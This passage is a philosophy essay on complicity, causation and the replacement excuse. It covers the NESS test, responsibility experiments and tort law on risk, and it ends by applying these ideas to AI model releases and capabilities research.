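George's job might be objectionable because it makes him complicit in what other people do with his work. On Kutz's view, people share responsibility for what they do together if each intends to do his part. In one of Kutz's examples, the wartime bombing of Dresden, a crew member shares responsibility for the destruction even if it would have been just as bad without him, and even if he opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge. George would be joining a common project too. But this view doesn't apply to the gunman if he and the other shooter act independently, because then they have no common project.

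In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) thinks it doesn't apply to ordinary shoppers either. He imagines Carla, who buys a dress from a national retailer called Big Box although she knows that child slaves made it. She just wants a dress and isn't trying to do her part in anything with the store's staff or other customers.

Katz prefers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's definition, under which a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to somebody else's wrongdoing and knew, or should have known, that she was doing so. He supposes that Big Box would drop the dresses if fewer than ten thousand people a year bought one, and that a million people besides Carla buy one, so her purchase changes nothing. To show that it still contributes, he compares it to a case in which ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him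 at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. It would be very odd to say that none of the throwers caused his death. Katz also appeals to the NESS test. Carla's purchase passes because it is a necessary part of many sets of exactly ten thousand purchases, although not, as he says, of the full set.

But being complicit may not matter much. Katz says that Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the main wrong by the size of the contribution, which shrinks as more people contribute and as more choices stand between the act and the wrong. Slavery is a terrible wrong, but Carla's contribution is close to a millionth, and Katz accepts that her purchase may be only slightly wrong. George's act would probably count as worse, since a laboratory has far fewer chemists than a chain store has customers. The measure hardly applies to the gunman, because he is committing a murder of his own,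 not helping with someone else's.

Budolfson objects that complicity is nearly everywhere. Almost everything we buy depends on transport, and therefore on oil companies that routinely violate important moral constraints. If such complicity gave us strong reasons not to buy a product, it would be hard to justify buying even a can of vegetables.

Budolfson proposes asking how *essential* the harm is to the act. Even if criminals who commit atrocities control the supply of avocados, buying one need not be seriously wrong, because growing avocados doesn't require atrocities. If avocados grew only when watered with the blood of healthy people, buying one would be much worse, even if the total harm were the same. This helps to explain why George's case seems more serious than the driver's. Harm is the purpose of a chemical weapon, whereas people could drive without damaging the climate if cars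 ran on something else. But on this explanation, George's contribution isn't what makes his case more serious. Budolfson intends the explanation to work even for acts that do no harm themselves.

### Harming someone together

Parfit's answer was that two gunmen can harm their victim together even if neither harms him alone. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) examines attempts to make this precise. They start from the view that an event harms someone if he would have been better off without it, which implies that neither shot harms the victim. The simplest extension uses Parfit's idea of a smallest group: several events harm someone together if he would have been better off had none of them occurred, and this isn't true of any smaller group of them.

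This rule excludes too much. Two people independently inject a man with different substances, each harmless alone but deadly when mixed. He would have lived if either person had not injected him, so each of them harms him. For the same reason, the pair is not a smallest group, so the rule excludes it, though it is hard to think of a clearer example of two people harming someone together.

Neil Feit's version avoids this result by also counting any combination of harmful groups. But suppose a man takes two pills for a terrible headache. Either pill alone would have cured it, and both together cure it but give him heartburn. Each pill harms him, because he would have been better off taking only the other one, so on Feit's version they also harm him together. Yet he would have been worse off taking neither, so on the matching account of benefit they benefit him together too. Carlson and colleagues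 think it obvious that the same events can't be both harmful and beneficial to someone overall.

Another of their cases is more relevant to George's. X shoots Z dead, and Y, who would have killed Z if X hadn't, then fires into the body. Z would have been better off only if neither had fired, so X and Y count as harming him together, even though Y's bullet did nothing to him. Similarly, if George's rival has applied for the weapons job, the weapon's victims would have been better off only if George had not accepted and the rival had not applied. So George and the rival together harm the victims, even though the rival never did any weapons research. Belonging to such a group therefore can't be what makes George's work objectionable.

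Carlson and colleagues conclude that harming someone means negatively affecting their well-being, and that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened can't fully capture this. In their example, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage, but would have dismembered him if he hadn't used techniques he learned in anger management. The philosopher is better off than he would otherwise have been, but Knight has clearly harmed him. If this is right, each gunman can individually harm the victim, and we don't need plural harm to explain why firing is wrong.

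### Is it only the attitude that matters?

A sceptic can reject all of these answers and argue that if an act leaves nobody worse off, perhaps only the agent's attitude is objectionable. Björn Petersson, whom Carlson and colleagues cite, holds that harming someone requires making them worse off. On that view, the second gunman has harmed nobody, though he may be a terrible person.

The sceptic can support this by varying attitude and contribution separately. If the second gunman's rifle had jammed, he would have contributed nothing to the death, but he would have been just as willing to kill. Katz describes a shopper who buys from a website that claims to sell fair-trade clothes but secretly gets them from Big Box. Katz thinks the shopper contributes to the company's wrongdoing but doesn't seem complicit, provided she reasonably believed the website. So our criticism seems to depend on the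 attitude and not the contribution.

Katz partly agrees with the sceptic. After arguing that Carla contributes to the harm, he looks to her integrity, her character and the disrespect she may show the slaves for further reasons against her purchase. He thinks this disrespect is better described as an offence than as a clear moral wrong.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, distinguish what makes someone blameworthy for something from how blameworthy she is. They argue that you are blameworthy for something if it happened because you didn't care enough. More exactly, you are blameworthy for a worse thing having happened instead of a better one, and the fault in your will has to fit what you are blameworthy for. If the gunman's hatred helps to explain the death, he is blameworthy for the death. If his rifle jams, he may be just as blameworthy, but only for trying.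 So the sceptic may be right that contributing doesn't make someone a worse person, but it can still affect what he is blameworthy for.

On this view, whether George is blameworthy depends on his motives. If he takes the job for the salary and never thinks about the victims, he may be blameworthy for what the weapons do. If he takes it to keep out a more ruthless chemist, it would be strange to say that he didn't care enough about them. This is plausible as an account of blame, but it doesn't settle whether he should take the job.

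The sceptic also has to explain why firing shows a bad attitude if the gunman knows that his shot can't make things worse. When Nefsky's rescuer gets into the canal, she shows the drowning man no disrespect, because she knows that the tiny rise in the water can't make things worse for him.

Shooting a man who will die anyway might seem wrong only because the gunman wants him dead. But suppose the gunman would never shoot anyone with a chance of surviving, and fires only because somebody has offered him fifty dollars. It still seems that he shouldn't fire. This is the best evidence against the sceptic, because the gunman has no wish to kill and his shot makes no difference to whether the man dies.

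But the gunman is still shooting someone. People have a right not to be shot, even if they are about to die anyway, and he violates it whether or not his bullet is among the causes of death. Neither George nor the driver in the doomed climate does anything like that to anybody. The gunman's case seems so clear partly because he does something wrong apart from any contribution to the death, so it is weak evidence for a general duty not to contribute to harms.

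### Reasons, wrongs, blame and repair

The claim that contributing "matters" could mean four things. There may be a *reason against* contributing, which other reasons can outweigh. Contributing may be *wrong*, meaning that the agent ought not to do it, all things considered. The agent may be *blameworthy*. Or she may have a *duty to repair* the harm afterwards.

The best way to look for a bare reason not to contribute is to make everything else equal. In one of Katz's examples, Carla can get an equally nice dress, at the same price, from a shop that treats its workers well, and clearly she should. But even a minute chance that her purchase would affect Big Box, or a slight concern about what buying there would reveal about her, would be enough to break the tie. So the example is compatible with a bare reason not to contribute but doesn't prove that there is one, and any such reason may be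 very weak.

Such a weak reason will seldom make an act wrong. Katz supposes that the fair-trade dress costs three times as much, and that Carla has a low income and needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school. He thinks buying from Big Box may then not be wrong, though it may be wrong if she could comfortably afford the fair-trade dress. Her contribution is the same in both cases. Budolfson describes a more extreme case, in which you are caught in a huge stampede that is injuring and killing people. Stopping would help nobody and would almost certainly get you badly hurt or killed, so you should keep running, even though you are part of the stampede.

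According to Torpman, people are to blame for contributing to a harm only if they acted voluntarily, could foresee the connection between their act and the outcome, and could have done otherwise. He also thinks that the prospect of blame gives people a second, *retrospective* reason not to contribute. But this reason can't be the original objection to contributing, because if the act weren't already wrong, nobody should be blamed for it and there would be no blame to avoid.

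Blame may not require a causal contribution. Torpman cites Goodin's view that a person can be blameworthy for voluntarily and knowingly being part of a group activity, whether or not she helped cause its result. A chemist might be blameworthy for joining a weapons programme even if all her experiments failed.

A duty to repair is the easiest of the four to base on a bare contribution, because it doesn't imply that anybody did wrong and somebody has to bear the cost of the harm. Unruh suggests that even if contributing doesn't matter morally, it might still help decide who owes compensation. Contributors don't automatically owe it, since Wright's "no worse off" limitation might excuse someone if the same loss would have occurred without any wrongdoing. But George can't avoid paying just by pointing to his rival. If his weapon injures people, he is a better candidate to pay for their treatment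 than a chemist who never worked on it.

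## How do people judge and behave when they could have been replaced?

People use George's excuse outside philosophy too. In October 2016, some British MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly supply the arms instead. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives this as an example of what others call the *replacement excuse*, the defence that someone else would have done the same if the agent had not. Psychologists have tested whether people hold someone less responsible when a replacement was available, and economists have tested whether people behave worse when they could use the excuse themselves.

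### Does a player have to be decisive?

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) compared people's judgments with Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives an act less responsibility the more other things would have had to change to make it decisive. Forty people recruited online saw results from an imaginary game show in which each contestant had to click a certain number of times on a dot that moved after every click. To win, the team needed every member to succeed in some games and only one in others. Participants used a slider to rate how responsible player A was for the team's result.

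In one set of games, the rules stayed the same and only the players' results varied. Player A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make him decisive, 58 when one would, and 82 and 90 in the two games where he was decisive. So even when A made no difference, he got more than half the rating he got when he was decisive, which fits the NESS test better than the but-for test. But a yes-or-no test can't explain why his rating rose as fewer changes were needed to make him decisive.

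A second factor was how *critical* A was, or how important he seemed for the team's success before anyone had played. Participants rated this separately, and their answers closely matched a simple rule in which a player is fully critical if the team can't succeed unless he does, and players who can stand in for one another divide the importance equally. In two games where A was equally close to being decisive, his average responsibility was 66 when he was more critical and 25 when he was less critical.

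The two factors can pull in opposite directions. For a team of two, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A these degrees of responsibility:

| Rule for winning | Both players fail | Both players succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 1/2 | 1 |
| One success is enough | 1 | 1/2 |

Participants' judgments matched the measure for wins but not for losses. They held A more responsible for a loss when both players had to succeed, even though his teammate had also failed and they would still have lost if A had succeeded.

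How much the team needed A explains both this result and how much credit participants gave him for succeeding. They gave him less credit when one success was enough to win than when the team needed both players. Sufficient sets could also explain the first result, since A's failure was enough to lose that game by itself. But they don't explain the lower credit, since A's success was also sufficient by itself when the team needed only one.

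How much people blame a player can depend on which teammates failed, not just how many. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested this with a team that needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. They compared two losses in which A and two other players failed. A got less blame when B was the one who succeeded than when C was, so people weren't simply dividing responsibility by the number of players who failed. The NESS test helps to explain this. If B succeeds, the team no longer needs A, so A's failure isn't a necessary part of any set of failures sufficient for the loss.

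A model that combined criticality with closeness to being decisive fitted the game-show ratings better than closeness alone (a correlation of 0.90 rather than 0.77). But a version that treated A simply as decisive or not fitted almost as well (0.89), so the evidence for closeness comes mainly from particular comparisons, such as the difference between 48 and 58.

The ratings may also partly measure how well somebody performed. In an earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure. Under one rule, the team lost if any player was off by more than two. A player off by four got more blame than one off by three, although either error was enough to make the team lose.

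### Replacements who did nothing

Everybody in these games had played, but George's rival has done no weapons research, so this case is closer to the one that Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) study in *If not me, then who?* They asked people to imagine a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor have built a ship, which takes one person from each trade. Participants saw how many other people in the village had each trade, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100. Under the NESS test, all three helpers are causes, no matter how many others were available.

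Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that a helper's rating would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose. If there are *n* possible replacements and each has a probability *p* of being available, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With three other tailors, it is 58% if each has a 25% chance of being free, and 98% if each has a 75% chance.

Three experiments each had 100 participants, half of whom judged craftspeople and half of whom judged gears in a machine that had spares. In the first experiment, ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the largest drop was between having none and having one. The second also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements who were all likely to be free got an average rating of 63, compared with about 70 if all four were busy. The third also varied how busy the helper had been. Replacements lowered ratings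 again, but how busy the helper had been had no clear effect on the ratings of craftspeople.

Among participants as a whole, having a replacement reduced the helper's credit only slightly, and some participants ignored the replacements altogether. A model with equal ratings was the best fit for 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment. One participant explained that the three trades had an equal part in the success "regardless of how many people were available". We would expect this from somebody whose reasoning matches the NESS test.

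The design may have made the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary life. In the first experiment, the instructions emphasised that the three helpers had played an equal part, and only the number of replacements varied, so participants who felt that their answers ought to vary had nothing else to base them on. Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) also corrected their description of the method in *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*. They had reported randomly assigning participants to judge craftspeople or gears, but the first 50 judged craftspeople and the next 50 judged gears. The lack of random assignment makes the two groups harder to compare, but it matters less for the main result because each participant rated helpers with different numbers of replacements.

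A more important limit is that the ship was always a success, so these experiments didn't test blame for bad outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replacements to reduce blame in the same way, but we can't assume that people who give a replaceable carpenter slightly less credit would also give George slightly less blame.

The replacement excuse also takes other people's choices as given, but one person's choice may affect what others do. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, especially those who knew they had this influence. So people may be less willing to accept the excuse from a famous chemist whose decision to join a weapons programme could encourage others to join.

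### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues (2020) studied what people do when their choices have real consequences. They showed 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a video of mice dying in a cage as it filled with gas. Then 124 of the participants each decided alone whether to take €10, in which case a healthy young mouse would die in the same way, or take nothing and let it live for about two years.

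The other 128 were in groups of eight and decided at the same time. Each could also take €10 or nothing, but if even one member of a group took the money, eight mice would die. Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and all 128 of their mice died. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if being in a group had no effect.

On average, nearly five people in each group took the money. Like the two arsonists, they all pass the NESS test, but a person would have made a difference only if no one else in the group had taken it.

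Right after the group members chose, Falk and colleagues asked them how likely it was that all seven of the others had refused, which would have made their own choice decisive. People who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have taken the money. About half put the probability above 10%. If each of the other seven refused as often as group members did on average, the probability was only about 0.2%. So most people had better grounds than they realised for the excuse that someone else would have taken the money anyway.

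These answers don't prove that people took the money because they thought they weren't decisive. Someone who has just taken €10 may find it comforting to believe that others did too, or may assume that most people think as he does. In a follow-up, people who weren't involved in the decision made similar predictions about what others would do. This is some evidence against wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the choices.

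If the beliefs did matter, a person who took the money might have been looking for an excuse, or might sincerely have thought there was no point in giving up €10 if the mice would die anyway. Falk and colleagues' model assumes that most people reason in the second way. They estimate that about 14% of participants would refuse the money even if they were certain of not being decisive, though this estimate depends on assumptions about how much people mind killing mice.

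The design probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. A person deciding alone could kill only one mouse, whereas a group member whose choice was decisive would kill eight. If people mind killing eight mice more than killing one, this difference should have made group members more reluctant.

Falk and colleagues found a similar difference when participants could either keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people made the choice a second time, those in groups became more selfish, but those deciding alone did not. In another version, group members chose one after another. Once they learned that somebody had already taken the money, almost all of them took it too.

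People may have taken the money in that last experiment because they thought they would no longer be contributing to the loss. Once the first person has taken the money, the donation is already lost, so anyone who takes it later is like the arsonist whose fire arrives too late. The result is therefore not clear evidence that people see little reason to stay out of a closed case, and it doesn't show how they would treat a case like George's, where the agent would do the work himself.

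### Can a social norm stop the excuse?

Other experiments suggest that the excuse doesn't always work. In a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling reported that the possibility of replacement had no general effect on behaviour. When there was a clear social norm against an act, participants behaved as if only their own conduct mattered. A working paper on the same question, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), added that without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

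In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, saying only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse. It would be too strong to conclude that norms eliminate that effect.

The mouse experiment is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Gassing a healthy animal for €10 seems like just the sort of thing a norm forbids, yet people did it more often in groups. Perhaps the norm was not very clear, since nearly half the people who decided alone were willing to do it. The timing may also matter. People in the mouse groups chose at the same time, whereas in the market cases Bartling and Özdemir have in mind, a competitor steps in only after somebody refuses. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to measure separately what people think of the act, then vary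 only the kind of replacement.

An earlier dispute about mice shows why experiments should vary one thing at a time. Falk and Szech reported in 2013 that people were more willing to let a mouse die for money in a market than when deciding individually, and concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir obtained the same main result, but further tests showed that the cause was repeated play, not the market. The main 2020 result avoids this problem because people made a single choice both alone and in groups. But the groups in that study also had more mice at stake than the individuals and could share the blame.

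### What if most people accept the excuse?

These experiments provide only limited evidence about whether the NESS test matches ordinary judgment. The test is consistent with people's tendency to hold someone responsible even when that person's act was not decisive. It doesn't explain why they give a carpenter less credit when other carpenters were available. A defender of the test can reply that the participants were rating responsibility, not causation. Someone might think that all three craftspeople caused the ship to exist and still think that the hardest one to replace deserves the most credit.

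The mouse experiment can help us predict when people will behave worse, but we should be careful about applying it to people at work. A student who makes one anonymous choice for €10 is in a very different position from a chemist or an engineer who would have to give up a career and whose colleagues would know her decision.

But neither kind of experiment can show whether the excuse is a good one, because the number of people who acted on it doesn't determine whether they should have. Every group member who took the money could have made the inefficacy argument and said, almost always correctly, that the mice were going to die anyway. Yet all the mice would have lived if everybody had refused.

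If a norm stops people from using the excuse, that doesn't show whether the excuse is valid either, because the norm might be mistaken. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who served six years in prison after helping to conceal the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". We could use evidence about the job market to check whether Enron would have found another CFO, but we would need a moral argument to show that this doesn't excuse what he did.

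## Can one contribute to a risk without changing its size?

In the mouse experiment, all the groups' mice died. But people also object to acts that could have done harm and didn't. In an example from Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is unhurt, so Beth hasn't contributed to any harm, but she has exposed him to a serious risk, and he could reasonably object to that.

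A *risk* of a harm is the probability that the harm will occur, and to *impose* a risk on people is to expose them to it. People have contributed to a disaster only once it occurs, but they have contributed to a risk as soon as the risk exists, and they may be to blame for it even if the disaster never occurs. So just as many people can together cause a harm that would have occurred even if any one of them had not contributed, they might together impose a risk that would then have been just as large.

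### Is it wrong to impose a risk that comes to nothing?

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can harm somebody who is never hurt and never finds out. He relies on Joseph Raz's view that living autonomously requires a range of options. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam no longer has the option of walking there safely, even if he never goes that way. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), Oberdiek treats this loss as a non-material harm.

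A review in Jotwell (2013), an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that a risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically. Another Jotwell review compares two threats to a person sitting in a chair: a contraption that will kill her if she moves, and a gun held by someone who means to fire it. The contraption takes away every option except sitting still, so on Oberdiek's account it seems the more serious imposition. But if she was planning to stay in the chair anyway, the gun is surely worse.

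Rowe argues that a risk is not a harm in either of the two main senses of "risk". In the first sense, a risk depends on somebody's evidence. Suppose Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that one chamber holds a bullet, when it holds a blank. On her evidence, Adam had a one-in-six chance of being shot, but Beth's belief can't set back Adam's interests.

In the second sense, a risk is an objective chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Suppose Beth now has a lottery machine that will fire a loaded gun at Adam if ball 13 comes out, and a perfect predictor knows that ball 13 won't come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

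Rowe still thinks Beth acts wrongly in both cases, though he believes imposing a risk is less wrong than it would be if the risk were itself a harm. That is enough here, because if imposing a risk can be wrong, people can contribute to a wrong even when no harm results.

Imposing a risk cannot always be wrong, however, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to stop a right against risk imposition from forbidding all ordinary activities. One is to say that only risks above some threshold violate the right, and the other is to allow people to impose risks if they pay compensation. The article finds practical problems with both, and concludes that this objection seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold is. Endörfer would also rather require compensation for the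 harms of very beneficial activities than prohibit the activities. But compensation is little help after a disaster that nobody can put right. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is reparable in principle if the damage would be more than anyone could realistically repair.

Judging people by the risks they impose appeals to anyone who doubts that blame should depend on luck. Suppose another driver, just as drunk as Beth, takes the same road and hits a pedestrian. *Moral luck* is the idea that the blame people deserve can depend on things outside their control, such as where the pedestrian happened to be. Someone who rejects moral luck will say the two drivers are equally blameworthy, and the obvious thing to blame them both for is the risk. Gunnemyr and Touborg's distinction allows a compromise in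 which the drivers are equally blameworthy but only one is blameworthy for an injury.

### Two firms and one risk

Suppose two firms, North and South, are each deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. The chance of a disaster is 2% if neither does, and 10% if one or both do. Perhaps the danger is that criminals will get hold of such a system, and one system is as useful to them as two. Both firms release their systems on the same day.

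If either firm alone had held back, the chance of disaster would still have been 10%. So by the but-for test, neither firm raised the risk. Yet the chance is five times what it would have been if both had held back. This is awkward for the idea that people have a right against risks above a threshold. If an act violates that right only when it raises the risk by a certain amount, neither firm has violated it.

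To apply the NESS test, we treat the 10% chance as the outcome. The set containing North's release and the background conditions is sufficient for this outcome, because the chance is then 10% whatever South does. Without North's release, the set is not sufficient, because the background conditions alone give only a 2% chance. North's release is therefore a cause of the 10% risk, and by the same reasoning so is South's. The firms are like the two arsonists, except that they produced a risk instead of a fire.

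This result doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens. If it does happen, we still don't know that either firm contributed to it, because it may have come from whatever caused the original 2% risk. Assuming the releases only add to the danger, there is a four-in-five chance that the disaster would not have happened if neither firm had released its system. Even if that is so, the criminals may have used only North's system, in which case South contributed to the risk but not to the disaster.

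Timing also matters. Suppose North releases its system in January and South in June. The chance is already 10% when South acts, so South resembles the altruist who brings a pint to a full cart. But a risk can last for years, and if North could still withdraw its system, South's release makes the risk more secure, because the chance would no longer fall back to 2% if North withdrew. If nobody can withdraw a released system, South's release still passes the NESS test for the level of risk in July, but it seems superfluous.

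The example depends on the risk levelling off after one release. In the last column of this table, each release adds to the risk instead:

| Firms that release | Chance of disaster if one release is enough | Chance of disaster if each release adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| One | 10% | 6% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

If each release adds to the risk, each firm raises the chance of a disaster by four percentage points whatever the other does. Each firm then makes a difference to the risk, even if nobody ever finds out whether it made a difference to the disaster. We can object to each release because it made a disaster more likely, without needing the NESS test.

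Some cases fall in between. If a second release raised the chance from 10% to 10.5%, each firm would make a difference of half a percentage point, and each release would also be a necessary part of a set sufficient for 10%. We would have to decide whether to judge a firm by the half point or by its part in the whole increase, which is much like deciding what a surplus vote is worth.

Some luck remains when we look at risk instead of harm. When one release is enough to create the full 10% risk, North raises the chance of harm by eight percentage points if South holds back and by nothing if South goes ahead. North may have no control over what South does, so people who reject moral luck shouldn't want North's blame to depend on it. On the NESS test, North contributes to the 10% risk either way. But a simpler view also avoids this kind of luck, by judging North on the increase it should have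 expected. If North thought there was an even chance that South would release its system, the expected increase was four percentage points. The two views differ when North is justifiably certain that South will go ahead. The expected increase is then zero, so the simpler view gives no reason to blame North, but on the NESS test North still contributes to the risk.

### When nobody can trace the cause

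Courts have sometimes held people liable for increasing a risk, or for possibly having caused a harm, when nobody could prove who caused it. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, at least ten or twelve years later. Judith Sindell had developed a malignant tumour and blamed the DES her mother had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's.

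The court started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a shot hit a man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so both hunters were liable unless one could clear himself. Everyone who might have fired the shot was in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five companies. The judges decided by four to three that she could still sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it couldn't have made the drug her mother took. One company had already dropped out by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

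Over many such cases, each company would pay roughly the cost of the injuries its own DES had caused. The dissenting judges objected that, in any single case, a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). Three men had each breathed asbestos dust at several workplaces and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. One of them, Thomas Fox, had worked with asbestos insulation for up to two years, often covered in dust from head to foot. He then spent 34 years at the Liverpool docks, where he also handled asbestos. The Court of Appeal applied the but-for test and rejected all three claims because nobody could say which exposure had caused the disease.

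The House of Lords reversed that decision, holding it enough that each defendant had breached a duty to the worker and materially increased his risk of the disease he developed. Lord Bingham pointed out that an employer could otherwise make itself immune to such claims by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos dust elsewhere.

Four years later, the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006) settled how much each defendant had to pay. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos dust while working for two employers and then while working for himself as a plasterer. One employer was insolvent. The Lords held that the other was still liable, but only for its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if defendants are liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage they have caused. Chances, unlike mesothelioma, can be divided among employers, just as people can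 hold different numbers of tickets in a raffle.

This was bad for victims, because insolvent employers were often responsible for most of the exposure. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Parliament then intervened, and anyone who wrongfully and materially increases a mesothelioma victim's risk is now liable for the whole loss. The employer in that case had added only 18% to a worker's asbestos exposure from the general environment, but the Court of Appeal had held it liable. If the risk is proportional to the exposure, there was only about a 15% chance that the employer's dust caused the disease.

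Even under these rules, a worker who breathes asbestos dust and stays healthy has no claim, because the judges used risk only to decide who should pay for a harm that had already occurred.

As in the polluted lake, no defendant in these cases passes the but-for test. But in the lake, the test fails to identify a cause even though we know how much everybody added, while in *Sindell* the difficulty was missing proof. If an old pharmacy record naming the manufacturer had turned up, the but-for test would have worked and cleared the other companies. Without such a record, the NESS test wouldn't have helped either, because nobody could tell whose DES belonged in the sufficient set.

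The trial judge in *Barker* said that either employer's conduct would have been sufficient by itself to cause the disease, but Lord Hoffmann corrected him. Nothing showed that either employer's dust was sufficient, and the dust from either one might have had nothing to do with the disease. If each had been sufficient, he said, the court would not have needed a special rule. Some asbestos cases may involve overdetermination, because a cell probably goes through six or seven mutations before it becomes malignant and asbestos may play a part in each, as Lord Phillips explained in *Sienkiewicz*. But the Lords created the rule because nobody knew what had caused the disease, not because they had found more causes than necessary.

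The asbestos cases are also weak support for holding North and South liable when one release is enough. Lord Hoffmann compared repeated exposure to asbestos to repeated spins of a roulette wheel, each of which makes it more likely that a given number will come up at some point. So each employer increased the risk, like the firms in the last column of the table. A firm whose release left the chance at 10% could reply that it had not increased the risk. But Lord Bingham's worry still applies, because if each firm could escape liability on the ground that the other had already created the danger, both would escape.

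### Can anyone cause a probability?

It may seem odd to treat a level of risk as something people cause. Lord Hoffmann remarked that everything has a determinate cause, even if we don't know what it is. If that is true of disasters, a 10% risk may only describe how strongly someone's evidence supports believing that one will happen. Such a risk can rise when nothing has become more dangerous. Suppose a researcher discovers that a system already in use is less reliable than everyone thought. On the new evidence, the chance of a disaster rises from 2% to 10%. It would not have risen without her report, but it would be absurd to say that she has imposed a risk on anybody.

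We could reply that North and South raised an objective chance. If one of the twenty balls in a lottery machine is fatal, somebody who replaces a harmless ball with a second fatal one doubles the chance of death, whatever anyone believes. Rowe's perfect predictor doesn't refute this, because he uses it to argue that the chance does no harm, not that nobody caused it. But we can count the balls in a lottery machine and run it many times, which we can't do with a disaster that has never happened. As Rowe points out, people usually can't tell whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is, so such risks give them little guidance about what to do.

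A better reply is to look at what the firms physically changed. In *McGhee* (1972), an earlier case that the Lords relied on in *Fairchild*, a man worked in a brick kiln where his employer provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in dust and sweat. He developed dermatitis. Medical experts agreed that washing would have reduced the risk, though they couldn't say by how much. But whatever the amount, the employer had not provided showers. Similarly, Oberdiek's trap is on the path regardless of what anyone believes about it.

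North and South can each be a cause of criminals' access to a dangerous system, because each release is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for that access. The researcher's report is not a necessary part of any such set, because it gives nobody access.

On this reply, the firms cause the criminals to have access, rather than causing a level of risk, and we object to that access only because of what might follow. We still need evidence to judge how dangerous the access is and whether a firm should have foreseen the danger, but we don't need a probability to decide who gave the criminals access. A firm that could not have known about the danger would still be one of the causes of the access, though we would have much less reason to blame it.

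## Which AI research, publications and model releases pass the tests?

North and South each released a finished, dangerous system on the same day. Real developers' contributions are seldom so clear. A research group may publish a cheaper way to train models, or a company may release a system slightly worse than one customers can already use. We can apply the same tests to such acts, but the outcome they might help cause, an AI catastrophe, hasn't happened.

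People disagree about whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe, and some critics think the idea mainly distracts from harms that AI already does. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 of the risks they rated, and above 10% for five, even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions. Any claim that an act is a cause of an AI catastrophe is therefore conditional on one happening.

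Other writers have applied the NESS test to AI, but mostly to accidents. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use it to decide who is causally responsible for an incident, and their main example is an imaginary collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. *AUDITA* (2026) uses it to audit harms done by groups of AI agents. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) applies Beckers's version to the acts of the systems themselves. Nobody seems to have applied these tests to a single *capabilities advance*, meaning research or engineering that lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, so critics haven't yet had a chance to find the mistakes in the application that follows.

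### Three advances

The first case is a published method that makes training cheaper. In 2017, researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, a design for neural networks. It outperformed the best translation systems of the day and cost much less to train. Nearly all of today's large language models use some version of it.

The second case is a release by a firm that isn't in the lead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 could already do this and was still ahead.

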